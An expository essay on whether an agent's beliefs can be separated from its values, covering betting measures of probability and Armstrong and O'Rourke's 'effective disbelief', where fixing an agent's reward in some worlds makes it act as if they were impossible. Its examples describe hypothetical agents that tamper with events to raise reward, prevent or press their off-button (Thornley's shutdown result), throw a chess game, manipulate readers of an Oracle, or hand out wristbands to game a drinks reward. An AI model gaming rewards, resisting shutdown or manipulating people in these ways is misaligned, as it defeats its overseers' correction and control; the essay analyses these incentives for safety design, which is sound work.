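# Ignoring a possible world and disbelieving in it: can an agent's beliefs be separated from its values?

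## Beliefs, values and what a bet reveals

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a company or a machine, chooses or ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. The standard theory derives an agent's choices from how likely it thinks each possibility is and how much it would value each result. This separation of belief from value matches common sense. A woman who stays at home on a grey morning may expect a storm, or she may simply hate getting wet. Either would keep her indoors, but most people would count them as different facts about her.

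An agent's beliefs may not always be separable from its values. Its choices depend on both, so a change in its values can sometimes look like a change in its beliefs. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use the term "effective disbelief" for cases where an agent acts as if some event could never happen, although a designer has changed only its rewards. Whether such an agent differs at all from one that really disbelieves in the event depends on what "belief" and "value" mean, and decision theory defines both fairly exactly.

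### Two acts in two worlds

A possible world is one complete way things might be, at a level of detail that depends on the agent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, a world is a consistent assignment of true or false to every proposition on which the agent has an opinion. An agent with opinions only about whether it will rain has two worlds, one with rain and one without. If the agent also has opinions about whether the bus will be late, there are four. An event is a set of worlds, so in the four-world case rain is the set of the two worlds in which it rains.

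The agent's probability for an event is its own degree of belief that the event will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can differ from the weather forecast. The probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1, and the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it happens. An act is something the agent can choose to do, and an outcome is what an act leads to in a given world. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. Engineers who set that number for a machine usually call it reward.

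The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates all this with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. With some invented numbers, and an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.4, the decision looks like this:

| Act | Utility if it rains (probability 0.4) | Utility if it stays dry (probability 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |

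The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities in the possible worlds, weighted by the probability of each world. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. So an agent that maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

Taking the umbrella makes the agent better off by 6 if it rains and worse off by 2 if it stays dry. If p is the probability of rain, taking it is the better act when 6p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means when p is above one quarter. Someone who sees the agent take its umbrella and knows the utilities in the table can conclude that the agent gives rain a probability of at least a quarter. Without the utilities, they can infer very little about that probability from the same observation. The figure of 7.2 doesn't help on its own either, because it already combines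 belief and value.

### Changes of scale

Some changes to the table make no difference to anything the agent does. Suppose one adds the same constant k to every utility. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the expected utility of each act rises by exactly k, and whichever act was ahead stays ahead. Suppose instead that one multiplies every utility by the same positive number. Then every expected utility grows or shrinks by that factor, and again the order stays as it was. Multiplying the umbrella table by 5 and adding 20 gives expected utilities of 56 and 50 in place of 7.2 and 6, and the agent still takes its umbrella. (A negative multiplier would turn the order upside down, and multiplying by zero would wipe it out.)

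Temperature works similarly. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different sizes of degree, and no measurement could show which is right. So it makes no sense to ask whether an outcome "really" has utility 6 or 50. Changing the zero and the unit preserves the ratios between differences. The umbrella's advantage in the rain is three times its disadvantage in the dry, 6 against 2 before the change and 30 against 10 after it. That ratio determines the threshold of one quarter, so the threshold stays the same.

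The probability scale is also partly a convention. In *Probabilism*, a chapter of his textbook on belief and rational choice, Schwarz remarks that we could equally have measured belief from 0 to 100. But once we assign 1 to certainty, we can't add a constant to every probability.

### The price of a ticket

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently took the older idea of using bets to measure belief and made it the foundation of an account of probability. According to Gillies's *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, after his death at 26, and by then de Finetti had already published. On their account, the only probabilities of rain tomorrow are the ones individual people assign, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may assign different ones.

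That leaves the problem of how to find out what a person's probability is. Ramsey considered asking people how strong their feeling of conviction was, but rejected this because the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with no feeling at all. Gillies gives the example that when he cuts a slice of bread to eat, he is quite certain it will not poison him, but feels nothing in particular. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Bets are convenient for measuring this because they attach a number to an action.

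Take a bookmaker who offers odds of three to one against rain. For each pound staked the bettor wins three if it rains and loses the pound if it does not. In general, an agent that accepts a bet wins an amount W with probability p and loses an amount L otherwise, so the expected gain is pW − (1 − p)L. Refusing the bet gains nothing. The agent should therefore accept only if

pW > (1 − p)L,

or, rearranged, only if p is greater than L/(W + L). At three to one that is one quarter again, and it is no accident that the umbrella had the same threshold: carrying one is a bet on rain that wins 6 and loses 2. Ramsey thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", and gave the case of someone who goes to the station and thereby bets that the train will run.

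To measure belief with this inequality, one varies the terms until the person no longer cares whether the bet goes ahead. At that point p equals L/(W + L). *On the Probability Concept* (de Finetti 1933) gives the example of a ticket that pays 100 lire if an event occurs. If someone values the ticket at 30 lire, their betting ratio for the event is 0.30, and this ratio measures how strongly they believe in it. (Someone who buys the ticket at that price stands to win 70 lire or lose 30, and 30/(70 + 30) is 0.30.) De Finetti requires the person to be willing to take either side of the bet at that ratio. In the version that Gillies describes, a psychologist asks the subject to name a ratio and only then decides which of them will back the event, so the subject gains nothing by naming a ratio higher or lower than he believes. De Finetti used to run the procedure on his students with the results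 of Italian football matches.

De Finetti gave an argument for why ratios obtained in this way ought to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a person sets ratios of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 on a team's winning, drawing and losing. A competitor can buy all three 100-lire tickets for 90 lire and collect 100 whatever the result. If the ratios are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the competitor instead sells the tickets for 110 lire and pays out 100. To rule out a certain profit at the person's expense, the ratios must add up to 1.

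### What the price takes for granted

All of this treats a sum of money as if it were an amount of utility. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in the eighteenth century that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man. He proposed that the utility of a fortune grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. In an exercise set by Schwarz, a person who owns £1 and thinks there is a 50% chance of rain can pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. If she buys it, she will end up with either £1.60 or 60p. The average of their logarithms is about −0.02, which is less than 0, the logarithm of the £1 she already has, so on Bernoulli's proposal she declines. An observer who inferred her degree of belief in rain from her refusal would put it at 0.40 or lower, when it is 0.50.

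Smaller stakes would solve that problem, and de Finetti's early papers rely on them. Ramsey objected that people can't be bothered to think about trifles, and set his stakes in utility rather than money. Gillies sides with de Finetti. He thinks a satisfactory measure of utility is virtually impossible to construct, but sees no great difficulty in finding a sum small enough to be safe and large enough to hold the subject's attention.

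Even with small stakes, inferring someone's beliefs from her bets also assumes that money is worth the same to her in every world. In another of Schwarz's exercises, someone with £100,000 faces a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would leave her with £10,000. On Bernoulli's scale, an extra pound is worth ten times as much to her if the catastrophe happens as it is if nothing goes wrong. She should therefore be willing to pay about 34p for a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens. If we took that price as her degree of belief in the catastrophe, our estimate would be nearly seven times too high.

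Wealth is only one reason a prize might be worth more in one world than in another; the person may also care about the event itself. Ramsey's method therefore starts from a proposition he called ethically neutral, roughly one that the person does not mind being true or false. Leonard Savage's later theory, which aims to derive probability and utility together from an agent's preferences, also needs an assumption about constant value. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a way to do without Ramsey's neutral propositions, so the question remains open.

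Taking a bet can also change the probability it is meant to measure. Schwarz is confident that he will not buy any bets today, but he would be foolish to pay 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if he buys none, because buying it would make him lose. The method works only for events whose probability does not depend on whether the agent takes the bet.

### Three meanings of "separate"

For reasons like these, Schwarz rejects the betting reading as a definition of belief. He still wants to argue that rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, so he imagines a double for each agent, with exactly the same beliefs but no desire except to get richer. Because the double values bets at their expected payoff, de Finetti's kind of argument applies to her, and whatever it proves about her beliefs also holds for the original agent's. This assumes that an agent's values can be changed while its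 beliefs stay the same, which might mean at least three things.

Saying that an agent's beliefs can be separated from its values might mean that an observer could work out both its probabilities and its utilities from its choices alone, if he could arrange as many choices as he liked. Inferring probabilities from the ticket prices attempts only half of this, since it assumes the utilities.

Or the claim might be about the agent's formal description. If a probability function and a utility function describe the agent, the question is whether a different pair would do just as well, apart from harmless changes of scale. De Finetti's work on comparisons of confidence suggests what an answer looks like. If we know only which of any two events a person thinks likelier, many sets of numbers will fit, since squaring them all, for instance, leaves the order intact. Schwarz reports a theorem that exactly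 one set also obeys the rules of probability, provided that the comparisons meet six conditions. Part of that uniqueness comes from the decision to use numbers that obey those rules. In the same way, a theorist who stipulates that a pound has the same utility in every world will get a single probability from the agent's ticket prices, even if the stipulation is false of the agent and the result misleads the observer.

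Finally, it might mean that the agent stores its beliefs in one part and its values in another, so that an engineer could replace either without changing the other. Schwarz, in *Bounded Rationality*, imagines such a robot, with opinions and goals about fifty independent propositions. It stores a probability and a utility for each of the 2⁵⁰ possible worlds that these propositions generate, which comes to more than two quadrillion records. The robot's beliefs and values are clearly separate, though real designs need drastic shortcuts.

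An agent may pass one of these tests and fail another. If the robot only ever decides whether to carry an umbrella, an observer who sees it take the umbrella cannot tell whether it strongly expects rain or strongly dislikes it, even though its memory holds separate records of the two. The reverse can also happen, because the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which acts an agent chooses and, as Schwarz stresses, leaves open how it arrives at them. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his theory and treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency, on the assumption that people act to maximise expected utility. On that view, an agent could have definite probabilities without any internal record of them. De Finetti's porter, for example, may well have quoted ratios that added up to 1 for every match without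 having a number in mind until somebody asked him for one.

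## A bettor whose reward is fixed when the coin lands heads

Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin toss, gaining 1 unit of reward if the coin lands tails and losing 1,000 if it lands heads. An ordinary agent gives each side a probability of one half, so its expected gain from accepting is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −499.5, and it refuses. An agent that is certain of tails has an expected gain of 1, so it accepts.

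Suppose an agent knows the coin is fair, but its designer has fixed its reward at a constant c whenever the coin lands heads. On heads, it gets c whether or not it takes the bet. The expected reward is therefore 0.5c + 0.5 × 1 for accepting and 0.5c + 0.5 × 0 for refusing. The 0.5c terms cancel, so accepting is better by 0.5.

| Agent | Its probability for heads | Reward on heads if it accepts | Reward on heads if it refuses | Expected gain from accepting |
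|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0.5 | −1,000 | 0 | −499.5 |
| Disbeliever in heads | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | +1 |
| Fixed-reward agent | 0.5 | c | c | +0.5 |

The disbeliever and the fixed-reward agent would both still accept if the loss were a million, or any other amount. De Finetti's tickets would not tell them apart either. For a ticket that pays 1 on tails, the fixed-reward agent will pay any price below 1, because the price costs it something only in worlds where the ticket pays out. For a ticket that pays 1 on heads it will pay nothing. Its betting ratios are 1 and 0, exactly as the disbeliever's are, and since they add up to 1 no competitor can make a certain profit from it. (If the stakes are also money, whoever covers the agent's losses will still be out of pocket by 499.5 a toss on average.)

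Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief. The worlds in which the coin lands heads are ignored worlds for the fixed-reward agent. It gives them their true probability, but nothing it does there affects its reward.

### The proof

Theorem 13 of their paper states the equivalence for any event Z and any reward R. It compares policies, which are rules for what the agent does in every situation it might meet. P(w | π) is the true probability of the world w if the agent follows the policy π.

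The disbeliever acts as if Z were impossible. It gives every world with Z a probability of zero, and divides the probabilities of the remaining worlds by P(not Z) so that they add up to 1 again. The value it puts on a policy is therefore

V(π) = [sum of P(w | π) × R(w) over the worlds without Z] ÷ P(not Z).

The fixed-reward agent keeps the true probabilities. It gets c in every world with Z and R in the others, so for this agent the policy is worth

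U(π) = [sum of P(w | π) × c over the worlds with Z] + [sum of P(w | π) × R(w) over the worlds without Z].

In the first bracket c is the same in every term, and the probabilities that multiply it add up to P(Z), so the bracket comes to cP(Z). The second bracket already appeared in the disbeliever's formula, where it was divided by P(not Z), so it equals P(not Z) × V(π). Putting these together gives

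U(π) = cP(Z) + P(not Z) × V(π).

If P(Z) is the same under every policy, the formula multiplies each policy's V by the same positive number, P(not Z), and adds the same constant, cP(Z). As in the umbrella decision, these changes of scale don't affect which policy ranks higher, so the fixed-reward agent prefers one policy to another whenever the disbeliever does. In the coin example, accepting has V = 1 and refusing has V = 0, so the fixed-reward agent values them at 0.5c + 0.5 and 0.5c.

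The proof doesn't depend on the details of R, so a designer can make the agent act as if Z were impossible without fully understanding what its reward will lead it to do. This is much of the method's appeal. The equivalence also holds partway through a plan, because the same algebra applies to the remaining choices after both agents update their probabilities on new information.

The theorem implies that an agent's choices do not always reveal its beliefs. Under its conditions, an observer could offer both agents every conceivable bet and see them make the same choices, even though one gives heads a probability of zero and the other gives it one half. Savage would call heads a null event for both of them. Fixing the reward on heads amounts to multiplying the agent's stakes there by zero, and other multipliers distort its apparent probabilities less.

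### A coin that the agent can influence

The last step of the proof needs an event that the agent cannot influence, meaning one whose probability is the same under every policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event unriggable. A coin in someone else's hand normally qualifies, but suppose the agent has a way of cutting the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, and suppose that tails is worth 10 to it. Its expected reward now depends on c:

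| Reward fixed on heads | If it leaves the coin alone | If it cuts the probability of heads to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 5 | 9 |
| c = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| c = 20 | 15 | 11 |

With c at 0, the agent prevents heads. With c at 20 it leaves the coin alone, and if it could raise the probability of heads to 0.9 it would do that, for an expected reward of 19. Only when c is 10 does it have no reason to interfere. The general formula shows why, once we rewrite it as

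U(π) = V(π) + P(Z) × (c − V(π)).

The agent gains from any reduction it can make in the probability of Z when c is below what it expects without Z, and loses from any such reduction when c is above that.

A true disbeliever would not give up anything for the chance to tamper with the coin, because it is already certain of tails, which is worth 10 whether or not it tampers. The fixed-reward agent with c at 0 would give up as much as 4.44 of its 10, since 0.9 × 5.56 is still about 5. So an observer who can offer to change the odds, as well as offer bets at the existing ones, can tell the two agents apart.

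The designer could hide the difference by setting c at exactly 10, but only as long as tails is worth exactly 10. If the agent finds a way to get 12 on tails, c is too low, and the agent will start preventing heads again. A compensation payment that changes with the agent's expectations could avoid this, though it has its own problems.

Elliott Thornley proved a similar result about agents with an off-button, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't prefer any of these actions for its own sake. If the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with it pressed, it will reliably choose to prevent the pressing. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button. The first case corresponds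 to a c that is too low, and the second to a c that is too high.

### What counts as having no influence

Checking that the probability of an event stays the same is less of a safeguard than it sounds. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn during their lives what their reward will be. In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent says, and the child chooses which parent to ask. Banking offers the easier rewards. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the probability of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, and the process is unriggable.

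In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that leaves the sides as they are but makes the reward depend on its opponent winning. Either way, the probability that the reward will be for a win by white is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still take the action, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

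The same trick works on our bettor. Suppose that heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 2, and that before the toss the agent can move its fixed reward, c, from heads to tails. Let Z be the event that the fixed reward applies. Z has a probability of one half either way, so Theorem 13 still holds. But the agent will move the fixed reward to tails, because this raises its expected reward from 0.5c + 1 to 0.5c + 5.

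According to the theorem, a disbeliever in Z would do the same. That disbeliever would have to be certain of tails if it leaves the fixed reward where it is and certain of heads if it moves the reward, even though moving the reward has no effect on the coin. This is closer to a belief in magic than to an ordinary mistake. To rule out such cases, Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter condition, which they call uninfluenceable. Under this condition, the facts about the agent's environment determine which reward applies, and the agent's actions can only help it find out which one. The fixed reward on heads meets the condition as long as the agent cannot change the coin or the rule that attaches the reward to heads.

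### Inside the ignored worlds

The proof also requires P(not Z) to be above zero. With a two-headed coin, every policy is worth c to the fixed-reward agent, so it has no preference among them, and the disbeliever's formula divides by zero. Any positive probability is enough for the theorem. If the chance of tails is one in a million, the fixed-reward agent still accepts the bet, for an expected gain of a millionth of a unit.

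A gain that small is easily outweighed, so it is important to meet the remaining condition, that nothing the agent does may change its reward in the ignored worlds. Suppose the designer makes a small mistake, and a thousandth of the loss on the bet still counts when the coin lands heads. The agent then gets c − 1 on heads if it accepted and c if it refused. With a fair coin, accepting is worth 0.5(c − 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5c, the same as refusing, and the agent refuses if any more of the loss counts. If tails has a probability of one in a million, counting about a millionth of a unit of the loss is enough to cancel the gain from accepting.

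"Whatever it does" has to include what the agent does after the toss. Suppose an agent that refuses the bet keeps its 1,000 and, if the coin lands heads, can spend it on something that raises its reward from c to c + 5. Refusing is then worth 0.5c + 2.5 and accepting only 0.5c + 0.5, so the agent refuses. Heads is no longer an ignored world, because the agent can now change its reward there. The constant c may vary between ignored worlds. It could be 3 if the coin lands heads on a wet day and 8 if it lands heads on a dry one, provided that the agent has no influence on the weather.

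### After the coin has landed

So far the disbeliever and the fixed-reward agent have differed only when one of the theorem's conditions failed. They also differ once the agent has clearly seen the coin land heads. To update its beliefs, the disbeliever must divide the probability of each heads-world by the probability of heads. Both are zero, so its probabilities for what happens next are undefined, and so are the expected utilities of its acts. The fixed-reward agent believes that the coin landed heads and can predict what will follow from each of its acts, but they are all worth c to it, so the theory allows it to pay its debt or set fire to the table. A designer who wants it to behave well after heads needs more than a constant reward.

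If the evidence is imperfect, though, the two agents can still act alike. Suppose each sees the coin through a camera that misreads it one time in a hundred, and the camera shows heads. The disbeliever concludes that the camera is wrong and bets on tails again. The fixed-reward agent now gives tails a probability of only 0.01, but it also bets on tails, because its choice affects its reward only if the coin landed tails.

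The disbelief can spread to other questions. Suppose the agent began with a probability of 0.1 that the camera was broken and read the coin at random, and 0.9 that it was working and had the usual error rate of one in a hundred. Again the camera shows heads. If the coin landed tails, the probability that the camera is broken and shows heads is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability that it is working and shows heads is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The disbeliever therefore raises its probability that the camera is broken to 0.05/0.059, or about 0.85. For the fixed-reward agent, a reading of heads from a fair coin is no evidence about the camera, so its probability stays at 0.1. But only the worlds where the coin landed tails affect how much it chooses to spend on repairs, and in those worlds the camera is broken with a probability of about 0.85. It therefore spends as much as the disbeliever would.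 An observer, who may not know a coin is involved, would greatly overestimate the agent's probability that the camera is broken if he inferred it from this spending.

### Asking for a forecast

It would seem simpler to ask each agent how probable heads is. The disbeliever, if it is honest, will say zero. The fixed-reward agent can still say one half, since it uses that number in its own calculations.

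Whether the agent will say so depends on how its answer is rewarded. One common way to reward forecasts is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating its real expectation. For example, we might count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and subtract the squared difference between the forecast and the result from the agent's reward. An ordinary agent with a fair coin does best to say 0.5. But the fixed-reward agent loses nothing on heads, and on tails it loses the square of its forecast, so it does best to say 0, the same answer an agent that disbelieved in heads would give.

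Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use this effect on purpose in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They worry that an Oracle, an artificial agent that can only answer questions, might choose its answers for their effect on readers. Their counterfactual Oracle is rewarded for accuracy only in the rare event that its answer is erased before anyone sees it. An automatic system then compares the answer with what happens. Otherwise the reward is zero, and people can read the answer only after the machine has been switched off. The Oracle's best policy is to report what it would expect if nobody read the answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

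They tested this on a very simple neural network, which had to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the network's prediction was published, the company made 70 per cent of what it would have made without one, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 with no prediction therefore made 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. A forecaster trying to make its published prediction come true would have predicted 10.5. The network's error went to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. This confirms that the scoring works as intended, but it tells us little about whether the network had knowledge that its predictions didn't reflect, because it received feedback only when its predictions were erased and so couldn't learn how publication affected profits.

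A designer can get both reckless betting and an honest forecast by rewarding them separately. The designer scores the forecast on both heads and tails, but counts the bet's gains and losses only on tails. The agent then accepts the bet at any odds and still says "one half" when asked about the coin. That answer can be trusted because the forecast affects the agent's reward on heads too, so the agent no longer ignores heads entirely.

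### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own example of effective disbelief is a robot that deals with guests at a function. Half of the guests are mature enough to drink. The robot can see only whether a guest looks mature, which is right two times in three. It can give the guest a wristband, withhold one, or ask for identification, which shows whether the guest is mature but reduces the robot's reward by 1. Then, with probability 1/100, a human checks the guest's identification. If the robot has made a mistake, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1. Finally, the robot decides whether to serve the guest a drink. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

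Each part of this reward works well on its own. If only the penalty counted, the robot would give wristbands to guests who look mature. For such a guest, the expected penalty is 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300 for giving a wristband and 2/300 for withholding it. If only the drinks counted, the robot at the bar would serve the guests who have wristbands and no others.

They go wrong together because the robot hands out the wristbands that later let it earn its reward for drinks. If it gives them only to guests who look mature, half the guests end up with one, and its expected reward per guest is 1/2 for the drinks minus 1/300 for the penalties, or 149/300. If it gives one to everybody, a human catches it only when the guest is immature and the check takes place, which has a probability of 1/200. It then loses 1 and serves no drink; otherwise it gains 1. Its expected reward is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.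 So it gives everyone a wristband and then serves a drink to everyone who still has one.

We can correct this by fixing the robot's reward at 0 in Z, the event that no human checks the guest. The robot then acts as if a check were certain. When a human checks, the guest ends up with a wristband if and only if he or she is mature, whatever the robot does. Giving an undeserved wristband therefore can't earn the robot an extra drink and can only bring a penalty.

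| Policy for wristbands | Expected reward under the original design | Expected reward given that a human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Give one to guests who look mature | 149/300 | 1/6 |
| Give one to everybody | 99/100 | 0 |
| Ask everybody for identification | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The 1/6 comes from the drinks, worth 1/2 on average, minus a penalty for the one guest in three whom the robot gets wrong. The redesigned robot multiplies the figures in the last column by 1/100, the probability of a check, which leaves their order unchanged. So it gives wristbands to the guests who look mature and serves the guests who have wristbands.

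The robot doesn't believe that someone is checking every guest, and the probability it assigns to a check falls as it works. If it gives a wristband to a guest who looks mature, and nobody takes the wristband away, the probability that a human has looked at that guest's identification falls from 1/100 to 2/299. But the probability of a check never reaches zero while the robot still has a drink to pour, so the robot always has a reason to prefer one act to another.

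The redesign cuts the share of immature guests served from 99 per cent to 33 per cent, but it can't make up for the robot's poor eyesight. The redesigned robot also turns away about a third of the mature guests, all of whom the original would have served.

The size of the fixed reward and the agent's lack of influence over the event both matter here, as they did with the coin. The robot expects a reward of 1/6 if a human checks and gets a fixed reward of 0 if nobody does, which is too low to make it indifferent to being checked. This is harmless only because the robot can't affect the chance of a check. If it could ring a bell that raised that chance from 1/100 to 1/2, its expected reward per guest would rise from 1/600 to 1/12, so it would ring the bell for every guest. A designer might not mind a robot that asks for more supervision, but a robot certain that a human was coming anyway would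 not ring the bell.

Leaks are a greater danger, because the robot's good behaviour depends on such a small part of its reward. Withholding a wristband from a guest who looks immature saves the robot an expected 1/300. If even 0.5% of the reward for drinks still counted when nobody was checking, giving that guest a wristband would earn it about 1/200, and the robot would go back to giving one to everybody.

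## Changing an agent's stakes instead of its odds

Fixing an agent's reward in some worlds multiplies its stakes there by zero. A designer could instead multiply the stakes by two or by a half, which would also make the agent act as if its probabilities had changed. Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* (2015) calculates the size of this apparent change.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to behave as if the odds on an event X were double their true value. The odds are the probability that X happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Armstrong leaves the agent's beliefs alone and doubles its utilities in the worlds where X happens. He thinks giving the agent a false belief instead would be dangerous, partly because the belief may not last.

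Suppose an agent gives X a probability of 0.2 and can accept or refuse a bet that gains it 3 if X happens and loses it 1 otherwise.

| Agent | Its probability for X | Gain if X happens | Loss otherwise | Expected gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| With doubled odds | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | +1/3 |
| With doubled stakes | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | +0.4 |

The original agent refuses, and the other two accept. Their expected gains differ by a factor of 1.2, which comes from the way probabilities have to add up to 1. Doubling the odds turns 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.4 and 0.8. These add up to 1.2, so we divide both by 1.2 to get probabilities of one third and two thirds. Doubling the stakes puts the same 0.4 and 0.8 into the sum but leaves out the division. If accepting is better than refusing by a when X happens and by b when it doesn't, the advantage of accepting is

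[2P(X) × a + P(not X) × b] ÷ [2P(X) + P(not X)] with doubled odds, and

2P(X) × a + P(not X) × b with doubled stakes.

The divisor is the same for every pair of acts, so the two agents always agree about which act is better.

Other multipliers work in the same way. Multiplying the agent's stakes on X by 10 makes it act as if X had a probability of about 0.71, and halving them makes it act as if the probability were one ninth. Multiplying them by zero makes it act as if X were impossible, the case Theorem 13 covers. In the example of the ticket on a catastrophe, a multiplier of 10 turned odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 10 to 19.

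Financial traders do the reverse, changing the odds instead of the stakes. According to *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, they often model a product as if losing money were more likely than it is, because this makes the mathematics easier. The inflated probability replaces the extra harm a loss would do.

### The choice of zero

Doubling a utility has a flaw that doubling the odds doesn't. Its effect depends on where the zero of the scale is, and that is arbitrary. (If we double 10°C we get 20°C, but if we write the same temperature as 50°F and double that, we get 100°F, which is about 38°C.)

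While the agent cannot influence X, the choice of zero does no harm. The bet gained 3 over refusing if X happened, and after doubling it gains 6, wherever the zero was. But suppose that the agent has refused the bet, that refusing is worth the same to it whether or not X happens, and that it can now raise the probability of X from 0.2 to 0.5. Here are three ways of writing down that agent's utilities, and what becomes of each when the designer doubles the utilities in the worlds with X:

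| Utility of refusing, before doubling | After doubling, if X happens | After doubling, otherwise | Expected utility if X has probability 0.2 | Expected utility if X has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −20 | −10 | −12 | −15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Before the doubling, the agent in each of the three rows doesn't care whether X happens. Afterwards, the agent in the first row will try to prevent X and the agent in the last row will try to bring it about, whereas an agent whose odds had really doubled would still not care.

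Moving the zero before doubling is the same as adding a constant to the utilities only in the worlds with X. The fixed reward c in the coin example was such a constant, and it caused the same trouble when the agent could tamper with the coin.

Armstrong's remedy is to choose the constant so that the agent expects the same utility with X as without it. One drawback is that the designer then needs access to the agent's probabilities, because they determine the utility it expects in each case. He could double the utilities without knowing any of the probabilities.

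The balance may also not last. Armstrong gives the example of a coin that someone the agent dislikes is going to bet on. Suppose the agent loses 1 if this person wins. Until the person picks a side, heads and tails are equally bad, and no constant is needed. Once the person has backed heads, the agent prefers tails and has a reason to interfere. To prevent this, the designer would have to add 1 to the agent's utility on heads in the worlds where the person backs heads, and subtract 1 on heads in the worlds where the person backs tails. Every other piece of news that might arrive before the coin lands would need its own correction. Armstrong says this is why utility indifference, his earlier scheme for removing an agent's incentive to influence an event, was so complicated. The *Forum Digest* (2015), a guide to online posts about controlling artificial agents, lists a further objection by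 Benja Fallenstein, who argued that one can still interpret the scheme as shifting the agent's probabilities, and that this makes the agent do stupid things.

### One number for each world

A commenter replied to Armstrong with a more general analysis of an agent that has to choose between two acts without knowing which of several worlds it is in. For each world, the commenter subtracts the utility of the second act from the utility of the first and multiplies the difference by the probability of that world. The commenter shows that the agent's choices between the two acts depend only on the resulting numbers.

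For the original agent and its bet, the list is (0.6, −0.8), with the number for X first. The sum is −0.2, so the agent refuses. When evidence arrives, we multiply each number by the probability of seeing that evidence in that world and add again. Only the ratio of those probabilities affects the decision, so if a report is three times as likely when X is true as when it is false, we can multiply by 3 and 1. The sum becomes 3 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 1, and the agent accepts.

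Doubling the odds gives the list (1, −2/3), and doubling the stakes gives (1.2, −0.8), which is the same list multiplied by 1.2. The two agents will therefore keep agreeing whatever they learn about X.

An observer who controls the evidence can discover that the original agent changes its mind when a report favours X by more than 4 to 3. He can then infer that the numbers in its list are in the ratio 3 to −4, but not which probability and utility were multiplied to produce each number. An agent that gave X a probability of one half, and stood to gain 3 or lose 4, would have the list (1.5, −2) and would respond to every report as the original agent does.

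An observer who sees only one choice learns only whether the list adds up to more or less than zero. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both think that research on making artificial intelligence safe has a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The research is then worth an expected 100,000 lives, fewer than they can save by giving their money to a malaria charity. Then April decides that the chance is 10%, while Autumn decides that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now think the research is worth an expected billion lives, so they start to fund it.

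April and Autumn make the same funding decision, but other decisions could separate them, contrary to the post's conclusion that we cannot tell them apart by their behaviour alone. Suppose someone offers them a ticket that pays a dollar to the malaria charity if the research works. If they value a dollar's worth of bed nets just as much whether or not the research works, April should pay up to ten cents for the ticket and Autumn no more than a thousandth of a cent.

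In the comments on that post, someone imagines having a business idea with a 10% chance of making $9 billion, and finding it more comfortable to think of it as a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $900 million either way. Suppose they then see evidence that is twice as likely if the idea will succeed as if it will fail. The true probability rises to about 18%, and the expected profit to about $1.64 billion. The 90% rises only to about 95%, but it would have to rise to 164% to give the right expected profit.

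Armstrong's exchange avoids this problem with evidence because it adjusts everything at stake in a world, while the entrepreneur has adjusted only the profit. If a buyer offers $1.2 billion for the idea, the entrepreneur should sell before the evidence arrives and refuse afterwards. But someone who thinks success is worth only $1 billion will sell in both cases, however good the evidence is. To use the comfortable probability safely, the entrepreneur would have to divide all the stakes in the worlds where the idea succeeds by nine, and multiply those in the worlds where it fails by nine. The buyer's $1.2 billion would then count as about $133 million if the idea was going to succeed and as $10.8 billion if it was going to fail.

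### From belief to utility and back

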